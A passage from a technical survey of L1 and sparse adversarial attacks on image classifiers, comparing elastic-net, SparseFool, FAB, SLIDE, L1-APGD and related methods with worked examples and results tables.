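| | MNIST, L1 | MNIST, L2 | CIFAR-10, L1 | CIFAR-10, L2 | ImageNet, L1 | ImageNet, L2 |
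|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.97 | 13.62 | 0.39 | 232.2 | 0.71 |
| Elastic net, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 2.00 | 8.18 | 0.50 | 69.5 | 1.56 |
| Elastic net, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 6.07 | 0.61 | 40.9 | 1.60 |

With the L1 rule, the L1 norm was 37% lower than the L2 attack's on MNIST, 55% lower on CIFAR-10 and 82% lower on ImageNet. However, the L2 norm was larger, and more than doubled on ImageNet. The largest change to a single value also increased, from a mean of 0.03 to 0.29 on ImageNet.

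The elastic-net attack also beat an existing L1 method, an iterative version of the fast gradient method, by 47% to 87%, even under the elastic-net rule. This result is weaker than it looks because the elastic-net attack had no serious L1 competitor in 2017. The iterative method moves along the gradient itself and uses the L1 norm only to set the step length, so it changes nearly every pixel.

On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, raising β from 0.00001 to 0.005 reduced the mean L1 norm from 11.03 to 5.15, but raising it further to 0.05 increased the norm to 6.57. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to excessive shrinking. At β = 0.05, each iteration moves every changed value back towards the original by 13 of the 256 brightness levels, which is probably too coarse for careful adjustment.

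The elastic-net results do not include the number of pixels changed, but the L1 and L2 norms give a lower bound, since any perturbation δ has at least (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)² non-zero entries. The average norms under the L1 rule give only a rough estimate of this bound, about 41 pixels on MNIST and 98 features on CIFAR-10. On networks of the same design, the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack needed 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 pixels (at most 39 features) on CIFAR-10. At β = 0.05, the elastic-net bounds drop to about 16 pixels and 28 features, so the default setting was probably far from the sparsest available. The L2 attack is much denser than the elastic-net attack at either setting, with bounds of about 130 pixels and 1,200 features.

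### Transfer to other networks

Like the L2 attack, the elastic-net attack broke defensively distilled networks when run on them directly. Chen and colleagues also tested whether examples made on an undefended MNIST network would fool a distilled one that the attacker had never used. To help the examples transfer, they raised κ, the lead in logits required of the target class. With κ = 0, only about 1% transferred for either attack. The elastic-net attack reached 98.6% at κ = 50, while the L2 attack peaked at 87.4% at κ = 40. When success required every wrong class to work as a target, the best rates were 87% for the elastic-net attack and 30.5% for the L2 attack.

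At κ = 40, 95.2% of the elastic-net attempts succeeded, and the examples that transferred had smaller L1 and L2 norms than the L2 attack's, so larger perturbations don't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues credit the shrinking step, which they think makes the attack more robust. However, they note that at high κ the optimiser may fail to find an example even on the original network, so some of the L2 attack's shortfall could come from failed optimisation rather than poor transfer.

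A follow-up, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), used the elastic-net attack against an adversarially trained MNIST model, one trained on attacked images to resist attack. The attack transferred best with β = 0.01. Targeted attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time at κ = 10 and 98.5% at κ = 50, but only 67.2% at κ = 70. The examples that achieved these high success rates changed many pixels. By the same lower bound as before, those at κ = 50 changed at least very roughly 130 of the 784 pixels in the distillation test and 150 in the follow-up.

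### Optimising the weight as well

The search over c is wasteful because each new value starts a fresh optimisation. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, adjust the weight during a single run instead. They describe the attack, primal-dual proximal gradient descent, as a game between two players. One adjusts the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ · log(1 + e^m), where m is the margin and λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

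The other adjusts the weights. It raises λ₂ while the model still classifies the image correctly, which shifts the emphasis towards causing an error. Once the model errs, it lowers λ₂ to shift the emphasis towards shrinking the perturbation. The printed formula reverses the misclassification test, but the explanation beside it is clear. The updates multiply the weights instead of adding to them, so the weights stay positive.

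The perturbation step resembles that of the elastic-net attack. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone, applies a proximal step that shrinks the perturbation, and then clips the result to the box. The proximal step finds the point that best balances a small norm against staying close to the proposed perturbation, and for L1 it is soft-thresholding. Matyasko and Chau derive a threshold equal to the step size times λ₁/λ₂. With a step size of 0.1 and equal weights, the threshold is 0.1. If the attack is failing and λ₂ has risen to 0.8, with λ₁ at 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.025 and more pixels can change.

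Proximal steps need no gradient of the norm, so they work even for the L0 count. Under a count penalty of weight μ (which includes the step size), keeping an entry v adds μ to the objective and setting it to zero adds v²/2. The proximal step therefore keeps v unchanged if |v| exceeds √(2μ) and otherwise sets it to zero, which is called hard-thresholding. With a cut-off of 0.1, a change of 0.12 stays at 0.12, whereas soft-thresholding by 0.1 would reduce it to 0.02. For colour images, Matyasko and Chau keep or remove all three channels of a pixel together, depending on the largest change among them, so the attack minimises the number of changed pixels rather than changed channel values.

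Soft-thresholding followed by clipping gives the exact step under the box constraint, but hard-thresholding followed by clipping may not. Suppose a pixel is at 0.95, the proposed increase is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.4. The increase exceeds the cut-off, so hard-thresholding keeps it, but clipping then reduces it to 0.05. The pixel now counts as changed but contributes very little. The exact step would have left it unchanged.

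Matyasko and Chau also consider penalties between L0 and L1, which add up |δᵢ|^½ or |δᵢ|^⅔. With the exponent ½, a change of 0.81 adds 0.9 to the penalty and a change of 0.01 adds 0.1, a ratio of 9 instead of the 81 that L1 would give. This is closer to L0, which counts both changes equally. The proximal step still has an exact formula. They do not state which of these penalties produced their L0 results.

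### How the two attacks compare

Matyasko and Chau tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, including Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. Each cell gives the mean L1 norm for the elastic-net attack, then for their own attack.

| | Standard model | Trained against L∞ attacks | Trained against L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6.21 / 5.87 | 6.73 / 2.32 | 11.96 / 10.93 |
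| CIFAR-10 | 2.90 / 2.58 | 5.63 / 5.09 | 7.79 / 7.16 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 15.61 / 13.48 | 40.42 / 47.87 | 166.27 / 165.71 |

The primal-dual attack found smaller perturbations than the elastic-net attack in eight of the nine cases. The gap was largest on the MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, probably because the two attacks start from different points. Such training can make a model insensitive to small changes, which leaves little gradient to follow at the original image. The elastic-net attack starts at that image, while the primal-dual attack starts from random noise of up to 0.5 per pixel.

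The figures in the table come from 100 random restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 10 on Restricted ImageNet. With 10 restarts on the two smaller datasets, the primal-dual attack still beat the elastic-net attack on all six models, and took 176 seconds instead of 4,812 on MNIST and 1,316 instead of 16,222 on CIFAR-10. With only one restart on Restricted ImageNet, it did worse than the elastic-net attack on all three models, though only narrowly on the standard one. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from being fast enough to run repeatedly than from better results in a single run.

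Matyasko and Chau may have slightly weakened the elastic-net attack by running it with β = 0.05, which is higher than the best value in the original CIFAR-10 tests. In the tests on the easiest target class, which are the closest to an untargeted attack, using 0.05 instead of the best value raised the L1 norm by only about 5%. That is too little to explain the 11% gap on the standard CIFAR-10 model.

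In the L0 tests, the primal-dual attack changed an average of 2.86 pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 model, compared with 3.98 for the black-box attack CornerSearch. CornerSearch did better when only one pixel could change, leaving 56.5% of images correctly classified, compared with 67.2% for the primal-dual attack. Cinà and colleagues later classed the primal-dual attack as fast but inaccurate. However, they allowed at most 1,000 iterations in their main tests, while Matyasko and Chau had allowed 50,500, counting 100 restarts and the final refinement.

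## Replacing the decision boundary by a plane: SparseFool

The elastic-net and primal-dual attacks take hundreds or thousands of small gradient steps per image. If the decision boundary were a plane, one step would be enough, because the smallest L1 change that reaches a plane can be computed exactly and quickly. SparseFool approximates the boundary near the image by a plane, solves this easier problem, and repeats the process from the new image if the model still classifies it correctly. The idea comes from DeepFool, an older L2 attack that shares two of SparseFool's authors.

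### DeepFool and its L1 version

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the original image and repeat three steps until the model changes its answer:

1. For each wrong class k, compute the true class's lead, m_k = Z_y − Z_k, and its gradient at the current image.
2. Treat each lead as a linear function. The points where it would reach zero then form a plane, at a distance of m_k / ‖∇m_k‖₂.
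3. Move straight to the nearest of these planes, by −m_k ∇m_k / ‖∇m_k‖₂².

DeepFool's first move lands exactly on the boundary if the classifier is linear, but misses it with a network, and the next round corrects for the error. Suppose an image has a single pixel x, which starts at 1, and the lead is x² − 0.25, which reaches zero at x = 0.5. The first three moves take the pixel to 0.625, 0.5125 and 0.5002. Further moves would bring it closer to 0.5 but never past it, so DeepFool finally multiplies the total change by 1.02, which takes the pixel across the boundary to 0.49.

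This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, applied to many variables. It doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, but it is fast. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, while an earlier optimisation-based attack took more than 50 seconds and found slightly larger perturbations.

The L1 version uses the L1 solution for a linear classifier instead, so each round changes only the colour value with the largest absolute gradient. An attack that succeeds in 20 rounds therefore changes at most 20 values.

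Modas and colleagues tested this version on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. It fooled the network on almost 100% of the images by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels at the usual input size of 224 × 224. But the method does not keep the new values in the valid range, and after they were clipped to that range, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

Clipping after every round didn't help either, probably because L1 DeepFool doesn't track which values have reached the limit of their range. If the value with the largest gradient is already at 1 and the attack raises it, clipping sets it back to 1. The image is unchanged, so the next round repeats the same step.

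### SparseFool step by step

SparseFool separates the search for the plane from the search for a sparse way to reach it:

1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool from the current image to find a point x_B at the boundary.
2. At x_B, compute w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus the true class's logit. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary.
3. Replace the boundary by the plane through x_B that is perpendicular to w.
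4. Go back to the current image and move the value with the largest |w_j| until either the image reaches the plane or the value reaches the edge of its range. If it reaches the edge first, continue with the next-largest |w_j|.
5. If the model still classifies the image correctly, return to step 1 with the new image.

The L2 perturbation from step 1 changes nearly every pixel, but SparseFool uses it only to locate the plane and then discards it. Modas (2022) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, that DeepFool linearises the classifier at the current image, whereas SparseFool linearises the boundary. Step 4 needs no passes through the model, so nearly all the computation goes into DeepFool.

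For example, in step 4, an image with three values reaches the plane when the changes to those values, each multiplied by its w_j, add up to 1.5.

| Value | Start | w_j | Room to move | Change | Progress towards 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 up | +0.20 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 down | −0.28 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 up | 0 | 0 |

The first value has the largest weight. To reach the plane by itself, it would have to rise by 0.375 to 1.175, which isn't allowed. L1 DeepFool would make this move anyway, and clipping would then leave the point a little over halfway to the plane. SparseFool raises the first value to 1, which leaves a shortfall of 0.7, and then lowers the second value by 0.28 to make up the difference. The third value doesn't change.

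For a given plane and box, this procedure finds the perturbation with the smallest L1 norm (though not necessarily the fewest changed values), because it always changes the value that makes the most progress toward the plane per unit of change. Every value changed in one pass, except perhaps the last, ends up at the edge of its range, so the changes are easy to see.

However, the result is exact only for a single pass. On the second pass, SparseFool minimises the further change from the current image rather than the total change from the original. If the new plane makes a pixel change from the first pass unnecessary, nothing in the method favours undoing it.

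### How flat is the boundary?

This approximation depends on the boundary curving little near the image. A boundary in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures, each measured along a different perpendicular direction, and the boundary is flat in directions where the curvature is zero. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) partly supports the assumption. It reports that the large majority of principal curvatures near natural images are about zero, but that the rest are not negligible. The most curved directions look like small patches of stripes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise shows two-dimensional slices of a boundary near one image that range from highly curved to mostly flat, depending on the direction of the slice.

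Modas and colleagues rely on the boundary's low mean curvature, which is a weaker property than flatness. A surface with curvatures of +5 and −5 has a mean curvature of zero but is a saddle. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they measured. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the boundary was more curved next to adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images, and more curved along adversarial directions than along random ones.

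This counts somewhat against SparseFool's plane approximation, because SparseFool always places the plane next to an adversarial example. But it then moves along the axes of individual colour values, which are neither adversarial nor random directions, so it is hard to tell from these measurements how much the boundary curves along them.

Sparse attacks also move the image far in L2 distance. The gap between a smoothly curved surface and its tangent plane grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point of contact. Suppose x_B is 0.3 away from the image in L2 distance, and a sparse attack changes ten values by 0.5 each, which moves the image by 1.58. The attacked image is then about five times as far from x_B as the original was, so the gap there is more than 25 times as large as at a distance of 0.3.

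An attack that reaches the plane falls short of the real boundary if the boundary bends away from the image. If the boundary bends towards the image, the attack crosses it but changes the image more than necessary. Modas and colleagues expected one pass to be enough, but added the outer loop because many images kept their original label.

SparseFool's behaviour on an adversarially trained model fits this explanation. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks, it needed a median of 2.44% of the pixels, compared with 1.27% on a standard network, but its average time fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds. Modas attributes the faster attack to flatter boundaries, and Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training flattens them.

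### Aiming past the boundary

SparseFool has one parameter, λ ≥ 1. The target plane passes through x + λ(x_B − x) instead of x_B, where x is the current image, so it is λ times as far from x. The extra distance leaves some margin in case the boundary bends away.

In the three-value example, setting λ to 1.5 raises the required progress from 1.5 to 2.25. The first two values can contribute at most 0.8 and 1.25, a total of 2.05, so the attack also has to raise the third value by 0.2 and changes three values instead of two.

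Modas and colleagues tried different values of λ on 4,000 ImageNet images. Values close to 1 gave the sparsest perturbations, but fooled the network less often and took more passes. Larger values needed fewer passes, sometimes only one, but changed more pixels. They chose λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10. The published algorithm stops as soon as the label changes, without checking whether any changes could be undone, so any unnecessary pixels that a large λ adds stay in the final perturbation.

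### The original results

Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA, the saliency-map attack, and with the one-pixel attack, a black-box method based on evolutionary search. They let the one-pixel attack change one pixel, then two, and so on until it succeeded. The table gives the median share of changed pixels and the average time per image.

| | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
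| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.28 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.73 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

On MNIST, SparseFool was 4.7 times faster than JSMA, and its perturbations were 2.9 times sparser. On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues report that it was 15.5 times faster, with perturbations 2.4 times sparser. The speed figure is the average of the speed-ups on the two networks, but the same average for sparsity is 2.6, so they may have slightly understated SparseFool's advantage in sparsity.

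JSMA was not a very strong baseline, though. Modas and colleagues gave this targeted attack a random target class but counted any wrong class as a success. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, JSMA had to change more than twice as many pixels to reach a random target as to reach the easiest one, so the choice of target may explain a good part of SparseFool's lead. The comparison also left out the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, which changed about as many pixels as SparseFool on CIFAR-10 in the later CornerSearch experiments.

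On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack needed a median of about two pixels, while SparseFool needed 11 to 13. Modas and colleagues could run the one-pixel attack on only 100 images, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. They acknowledge that their solution is often suboptimal and say they traded some sparsity for speed. SparseFool was about 270 times faster and used about a hundredth of the queries.

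Speed matters most on ImageNet, where the other two attacks were too slow to run. SparseFool fooled four networks on all 4,000 images. The median share of changed pixels ranged from 0.14% to 0.29% and averaged 0.21% across the networks. The attack took about 7 seconds per image. On VGG-16 the median was 0.18%, almost five times the share that L1 DeepFool changed when allowed to use invalid values.

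For Inception-v3, SparseFool's median of 0.14% is about 125 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels on ImageNet images when any wrong class counted as success. One figure is a median and the other a mean, and they come from different images, but they suggest that Carlini and Wagner's slower attack may find sparser perturbations on ImageNet too.

Modas and colleagues also changed randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, as many in each channel as SparseFool typically changed. This fooled the networks on 10% to 18% of the images, so SparseFool's choice of pixels matters. The 18% was for VGG-16, where the random noise fooled the network more often than the clipped L1 DeepFool perturbations did, although the noise also changed more pixels.

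A further test on 100 ImageNet images limited how much each value could change. Once the limit reached about 25 of the 256 brightness levels, raising it further hardly reduced the number of changed pixels. This is surprising, because if the boundary were a plane, a larger change to one value could replace smaller changes to several others. Perhaps the plane approximates the boundary poorly at larger changes, so raising the limit helps little.

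### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

SparseFool accounts for the box constraint, but neither its later passes nor its stopping rule keeps the image close to the original. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) addresses both problems with FAB, an attack for L1, L2 and L∞. FAB makes a new linear approximation at every iteration, as DeepFool does, and picks the class whose plane is nearest.

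FAB then computes two projections onto the part of that plane that lies inside the box. P(x) is the allowed point nearest the current image x, and P(x₀) is the allowed point nearest the original image x₀. The next image is a weighted average of the two:

x_next = (1 − α) · P(x) + α · P(x₀), where α = min( d / (d + d₀), α_max )

Here d and d₀ are the distances that the two projections cover. If the current image is 0.05 from the plane and the original is 0.95 from it, α is 0.05. The weight on the original shrinks near the boundary because the plane is an approximation made at the current image and may be inaccurate as far away as the original. Croce and Hein set α_max to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the weight on the original never exceeds 0.1. They also lengthen each move by 5% to help it cross the boundary, and clip the result.

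*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes algorithms for computing the projections in time that grows like d log d for d input values, about the same as sorting them. With the L1 norm, the projection is the same problem that SparseFool solves in step 4. If the plane lies entirely outside the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box nearest the plane, whereas SparseFool's published algorithm has no rule for this case.

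When the model misclassifies the new image, FAB records the image if it is the closest to the original so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original, and continues. Over 100 iterations it crosses the boundary repeatedly, ideally at points closer and closer to the original. A short search along the line between the best image and the original then removes any perturbation not needed for misclassification.

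These steps shrink unnecessary changes but don't remove them. If neither projection affects a change, averaging and moving back reduce it by at most 19% per iteration. An unnecessary change of 0.5 is therefore still at least 0.06 after ten iterations. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, so it counts in full towards the L0 norm.

Croce and Hein tested the L1 version on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models, with five L1 budgets for each. The table gives the average share of images that the models still classified correctly, so a lower share means a stronger attack.

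| | All six models | Without the MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 33.3% | 33.8% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 29.5% | 32.1% |

SparseFool, which Croce and Hein reimplemented, left 64.5% of the images correctly classified across all six models, but it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest L1 norm.

FAB's lead over the elastic-net attack comes almost entirely from one model, on which FAB is ahead only with restarts. With an L1 budget of 12.5, the elastic-net attack left 14.6% of the images correctly classified, while FAB left 35.6% after a single run, 7.7% with 10 restarts, and 0.5% with 100. Random starting points probably helped the primal-dual attack on such a model too, so a good starting point may matter more there than how the attack approximates the boundary.

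On the other models, FAB's main advantage is its speed. With 10 restarts it took 161 seconds for 1,000 MNIST images and 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 606 and 3,398 seconds for the elastic-net attack. But it needs the gradients of all the classes at every iteration, which becomes slow with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore describe a version that approximates only the boundary with one class chosen in advance, usually the class with the second-highest score.

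## Gradient ascent inside an L1 ball

The elastic-net attack, SparseFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack are all minimum-norm attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a fixed-budget attack, which looks for the perturbation of size at most ε that raises the model's loss the most. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Move along the gradient: u = x⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · s(g), where g is the gradient of the loss at the current image x⁽ⁱ⁾, s turns it into a direction and η is the step size.
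2. Project: replace u by the nearest allowed image, measured in Euclidean distance.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss. PGD has a standard form for L2 and L∞ budgets, but its early L1 versions were weaker than the best non-PGD L1 attacks.

### Why the textbook step is slow

PGD normally moves in the steepest direction, the one in which a step of a given length would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. With the L∞ norm, that step changes every value by the same amount. With the L1 norm, it changes only the value with the largest absolute gradient, for the same reason that the L1 solution for a linear classifier changes only one pixel. An attack with 100 iterations can then change at most 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, even though each iteration computes the gradient for all of them.

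*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduces SLIDE, an L1 attack designed to be fast enough to run on every image during training. At each step, SLIDE selects a fixed fraction of the image's values, those with the largest gradient magnitudes, and moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the fraction is 1%, SLIDE moves 31 values of a CIFAR-10 image per step, and a step of total size 3 moves each by about 0.1. It skips any value already at 0 or 1 if the gradient would push it out of range.

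SLIDE then projects the perturbation onto the L1 ball, the set of perturbations with an L1 norm of at most ε. This projection is soft-thresholding, as in the elastic-net attack, but with a threshold that brings the L1 norm to exactly ε.

On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, SLIDE reached a much higher loss than one-value PGD in runs of up to 1,000 steps. It was also competitive with the slower elastic-net attack. With a budget of about 7.8 and 20 restarts, SLIDE left 66.6% of images correctly classified on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, the same as the elastic-net attack. On a model trained against L∞ attacks, SLIDE left 19.4% correctly classified and the elastic-net attack left 17.6%.

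SLIDE left 66.9% of the digits correctly classified on an MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, while a black-box attack left only 15.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the model's first layer, which had learned to filter out pixel values below 0.3. A black pixel therefore has almost no gradient until its value rises above 0.3. Random starting noise can raise it that far, which may be why such noise helped the primal-dual and Fast Adaptive Boundary attacks on similar models.

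### Budget lost at the edge of the box

SLIDE projects onto the L1 ball and then clips the image to the box of valid pixel values. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) points out that the allowed images lie in the intersection of the ball and the box, and that projecting and then clipping does not give the nearest point in that intersection.

Suppose the budget is 1 and a gradient step proposes to raise three values by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4.

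| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Room to rise | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | |
| Proposed change | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Projected onto the ball | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Then clipped | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Exact projection | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

Projecting onto the L1 ball subtracts 0.3 from each change, which leaves a change of 0.6 for a value that can rise by only 0.1. Clipping then reduces that change to 0.1, so half the budget goes unused. The exact projection limits the first change to 0.1, so it subtracts only 0.05 from each of the other two.

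For a proposed change of size |vᵢ| and room rᵢ in that direction, the exact projection makes a change of size

max( 0, min( |vᵢ| − λ, rᵢ ) )

with the same λ for every value. If the changes already fit the budget after clipping, λ is zero. Otherwise, the attack has to find the λ that makes them add up to ε. As λ rises, the total falls along a line whose slope changes only where λ passes |vᵢ| or |vᵢ| − rᵢ for some value. The algorithm sorts these points, 6,144 of them for a CIFAR-10 image, finds the two between which the total reaches ε, and solves for λ there. Its running time grows like d log d for d values, as it does for a sorting-based projection onto the ball alone, and it needs no passes through the model. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use the same formula but find λ by repeatedly halving an interval.

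Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection never uses less of the budget than projecting and clipping, and that it uses strictly more under fairly weak conditions. They also simulate single steps from random images. When the step changes fewer than about 50 values, as SLIDE's does on CIFAR-10, projecting and clipping leaves the image far inside the ball, whereas the exact projection keeps it on the surface. A later step can use the remaining budget, but clipping may again leave some of it unused, which makes parts of the allowed set hard for the attack to reach.

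The box constraint on pixel values weakens L1 attacks more than L2 and L∞ attacks because L1 budgets are much larger. Croce and Hein use an L1 budget of 12 in their CIFAR-10 tests, while the usual budgets are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

### The steepest step inside the box

The box also changes the steepest direction. Suppose the loss rises by 4, 3 and 2 per unit of change in the three values above. Without the box, the best step uses the whole budget of 1 on the first value. With the box, the first value can change by only 0.1, so the second changes by its full 0.7 and the third by the remaining 0.2. In general, the steepest step moves values to the edge of their range, starting with the largest gradient, until the budget runs out, just as SparseFool does when moving toward a plane.

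The number of values this step changes depends on how much room each has. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average room is 0.5, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values (the exact expected number is 24.67). Pixel values in real images are less evenly spread. On MNIST, most pixels are pure black or white and have either full room or none, so the number would be closer to 12.

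This gives some support to SLIDE's approach of moving many values at once, which Tramèr and Boneh had adopted for efficiency. On CIFAR-10, SLIDE's 31 values are close to the expected 25. On ImageNet, where Croce and Hein used a budget of 60, the same reasoning gives about 120 values, and the fraction that worked best for SLIDE was 0.1%, or about 150 values at the usual input size. The best fraction still varies with the image and the gradient.

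*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) had already described an L1 attack with a box-aware step. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which finds the allowed image that is best according to the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. Tramèr and Boneh tested a Frank–Wolfe attack and found it much weaker than SLIDE, despite its box-aware step. They suspected this was because its step size, which shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k iterations, gives the early steps too much influence.

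### How L1-APGD adapts its steps

Croce and Hein's L1-APGD combines the exact projection with steps like SLIDE's, but during the run it adjusts the step size and how many values each step changes. It doesn't use the steepest step directly, because changing about 25 values at a time would be too slow with only 100 iterations.

The first steps move a fifth of all values, 614 on CIFAR-10, and the initial step size equals the whole budget. With a budget of 12, each value therefore moves by about 0.02. After every 4% of the iterations, the attack makes two adjustments:

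- It sets the number of values to move to two-thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far.
- If that number has fallen by more than 5% since the last adjustment, it resets the step size to ε and restarts from the best image. Otherwise it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10.

For example, if the best perturbation changes 450 values at the first adjustment, the next steps move 300 values by 0.04 each, for a total step of 12. If it still changes 450 values at the second adjustment, the attack keeps moving 300 values but reduces the total step to 8. It does this because a perturbation that has stopped getting sparser is probably close to a good solution, which large steps will keep overshooting. If the perturbation is still getting sparser, there are new combinations of values to explore, so the steps stay large. Towards the end of a run, the steps move about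 2ε values on average, which is roughly the theoretical number, although the rules do not enforce this.

The full version also starts with a larger ball and shrinks it in stages. The radius is 3ε for the first 30% of the iterations, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the last 40%. Between stages, the attack projects the best image onto the next, smaller set.

Croce and Hein use a larger ball because the best perturbations probably lie on the corners and edges of the small ball, which are hard to find from inside it. The same points lie in the interior of the larger ball. Suppose the budget is 1 and the attack has raised the wrong one of two values by 1. To switch to the other within the budget, it has to lower the first while raising the second, and halfway there both changes may be too small to affect the model. With a budget of 3, it can raise the second before lowering the first.

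### Comparisons with other L1 attacks

Croce and Hein tested the attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images for each model and an L1 budget of 12. The table gives the percentage of images that each of four models still classified correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. ALMA is based on augmented Lagrangians, and the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except the elastic-net attack, which ran for 100 at each of nine values of c.

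| Model trained against | Elastic net | ALMA | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | Fast Adaptive Boundary | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 64.6 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 61.3 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 51.6 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 54.6 | 49.7 |
| L2 attacks | 37.7 | 45.2 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 27.1 |
| L∞ attacks | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 20.9 | 8.0 |

L1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on 11 of the 12 models. It led the runner-up by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the four models whose training included L1 attacks, and by 3.8 to 5.3 points on the other seven. On one network, it took 27 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 25 for SLIDE, 105 for the elastic-net attack and 149 for the Brendel–Bethge attack. On ImageNet, the Brendel–Bethge attack took 14 times as long as L1-APGD.

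More computation narrows the gap in the table between the Brendel–Bethge attack and L1-APGD. With ten restarts, Brendel–Bethge reduced the L2-trained model's accuracy to 24.2%, the same as L1-APGD with five restarts for each of two loss functions. On the L1-trained model, it reduced accuracy to 59.9%, slightly lower than L1-APGD's 60.3%.

L1-APGD differs from SLIDE in several ways, and tests on two models help separate their effects. The exact projection alone improved SLIDE slightly, the adaptive steps gave a larger improvement, and starting with a larger radius improved the results further. L1-APGD with 25 iterations also beat SLIDE with 100.

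Tuning the fraction of values that SLIDE moves closes only part of its gap to L1-APGD. Croce and Hein tried five fractions from 0.1% to 10% on 12 models. The default of 1% was best on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one, but L1-APGD beat the best SLIDE setting on 11 of the 12. On the L1-trained model, for example, raising the fraction from 1% to 3% lowered accuracy under SLIDE from 66.6% to 64.4%, still 3.1 points higher than under L1-APGD.

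### A fixed fraction in training

Using a fixed fraction is a bigger problem in training, because the model can learn to resist the attack's fixed pattern. When Croce and Hein trained a model on examples from a ten-step SLIDE attack that moved 1% of the values, the model appeared robust at first. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy against L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, although it still resisted SLIDE. Tramèr and Boneh had solved a similar problem by choosing a random fraction between 0.5% and 20% for each attack and doubling the number of steps to 20.

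Moving 5% of the values prevented the collapse, but the model then reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. Training with ten steps of L1-APGD gave 59.7% accuracy against five other attacks combined, 7.9 points more than the next-best model. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's examples all have similar sparsity and that training therefore never covers the rest of the allowed set.

### L1-AutoAttack

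An attack that works well on most models can still fail badly on one. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks into L1-AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it:

- L1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, with five runs of 100 iterations.
- L1-APGD on a targeted ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a constant, also with five runs.
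- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
- L1-Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries.

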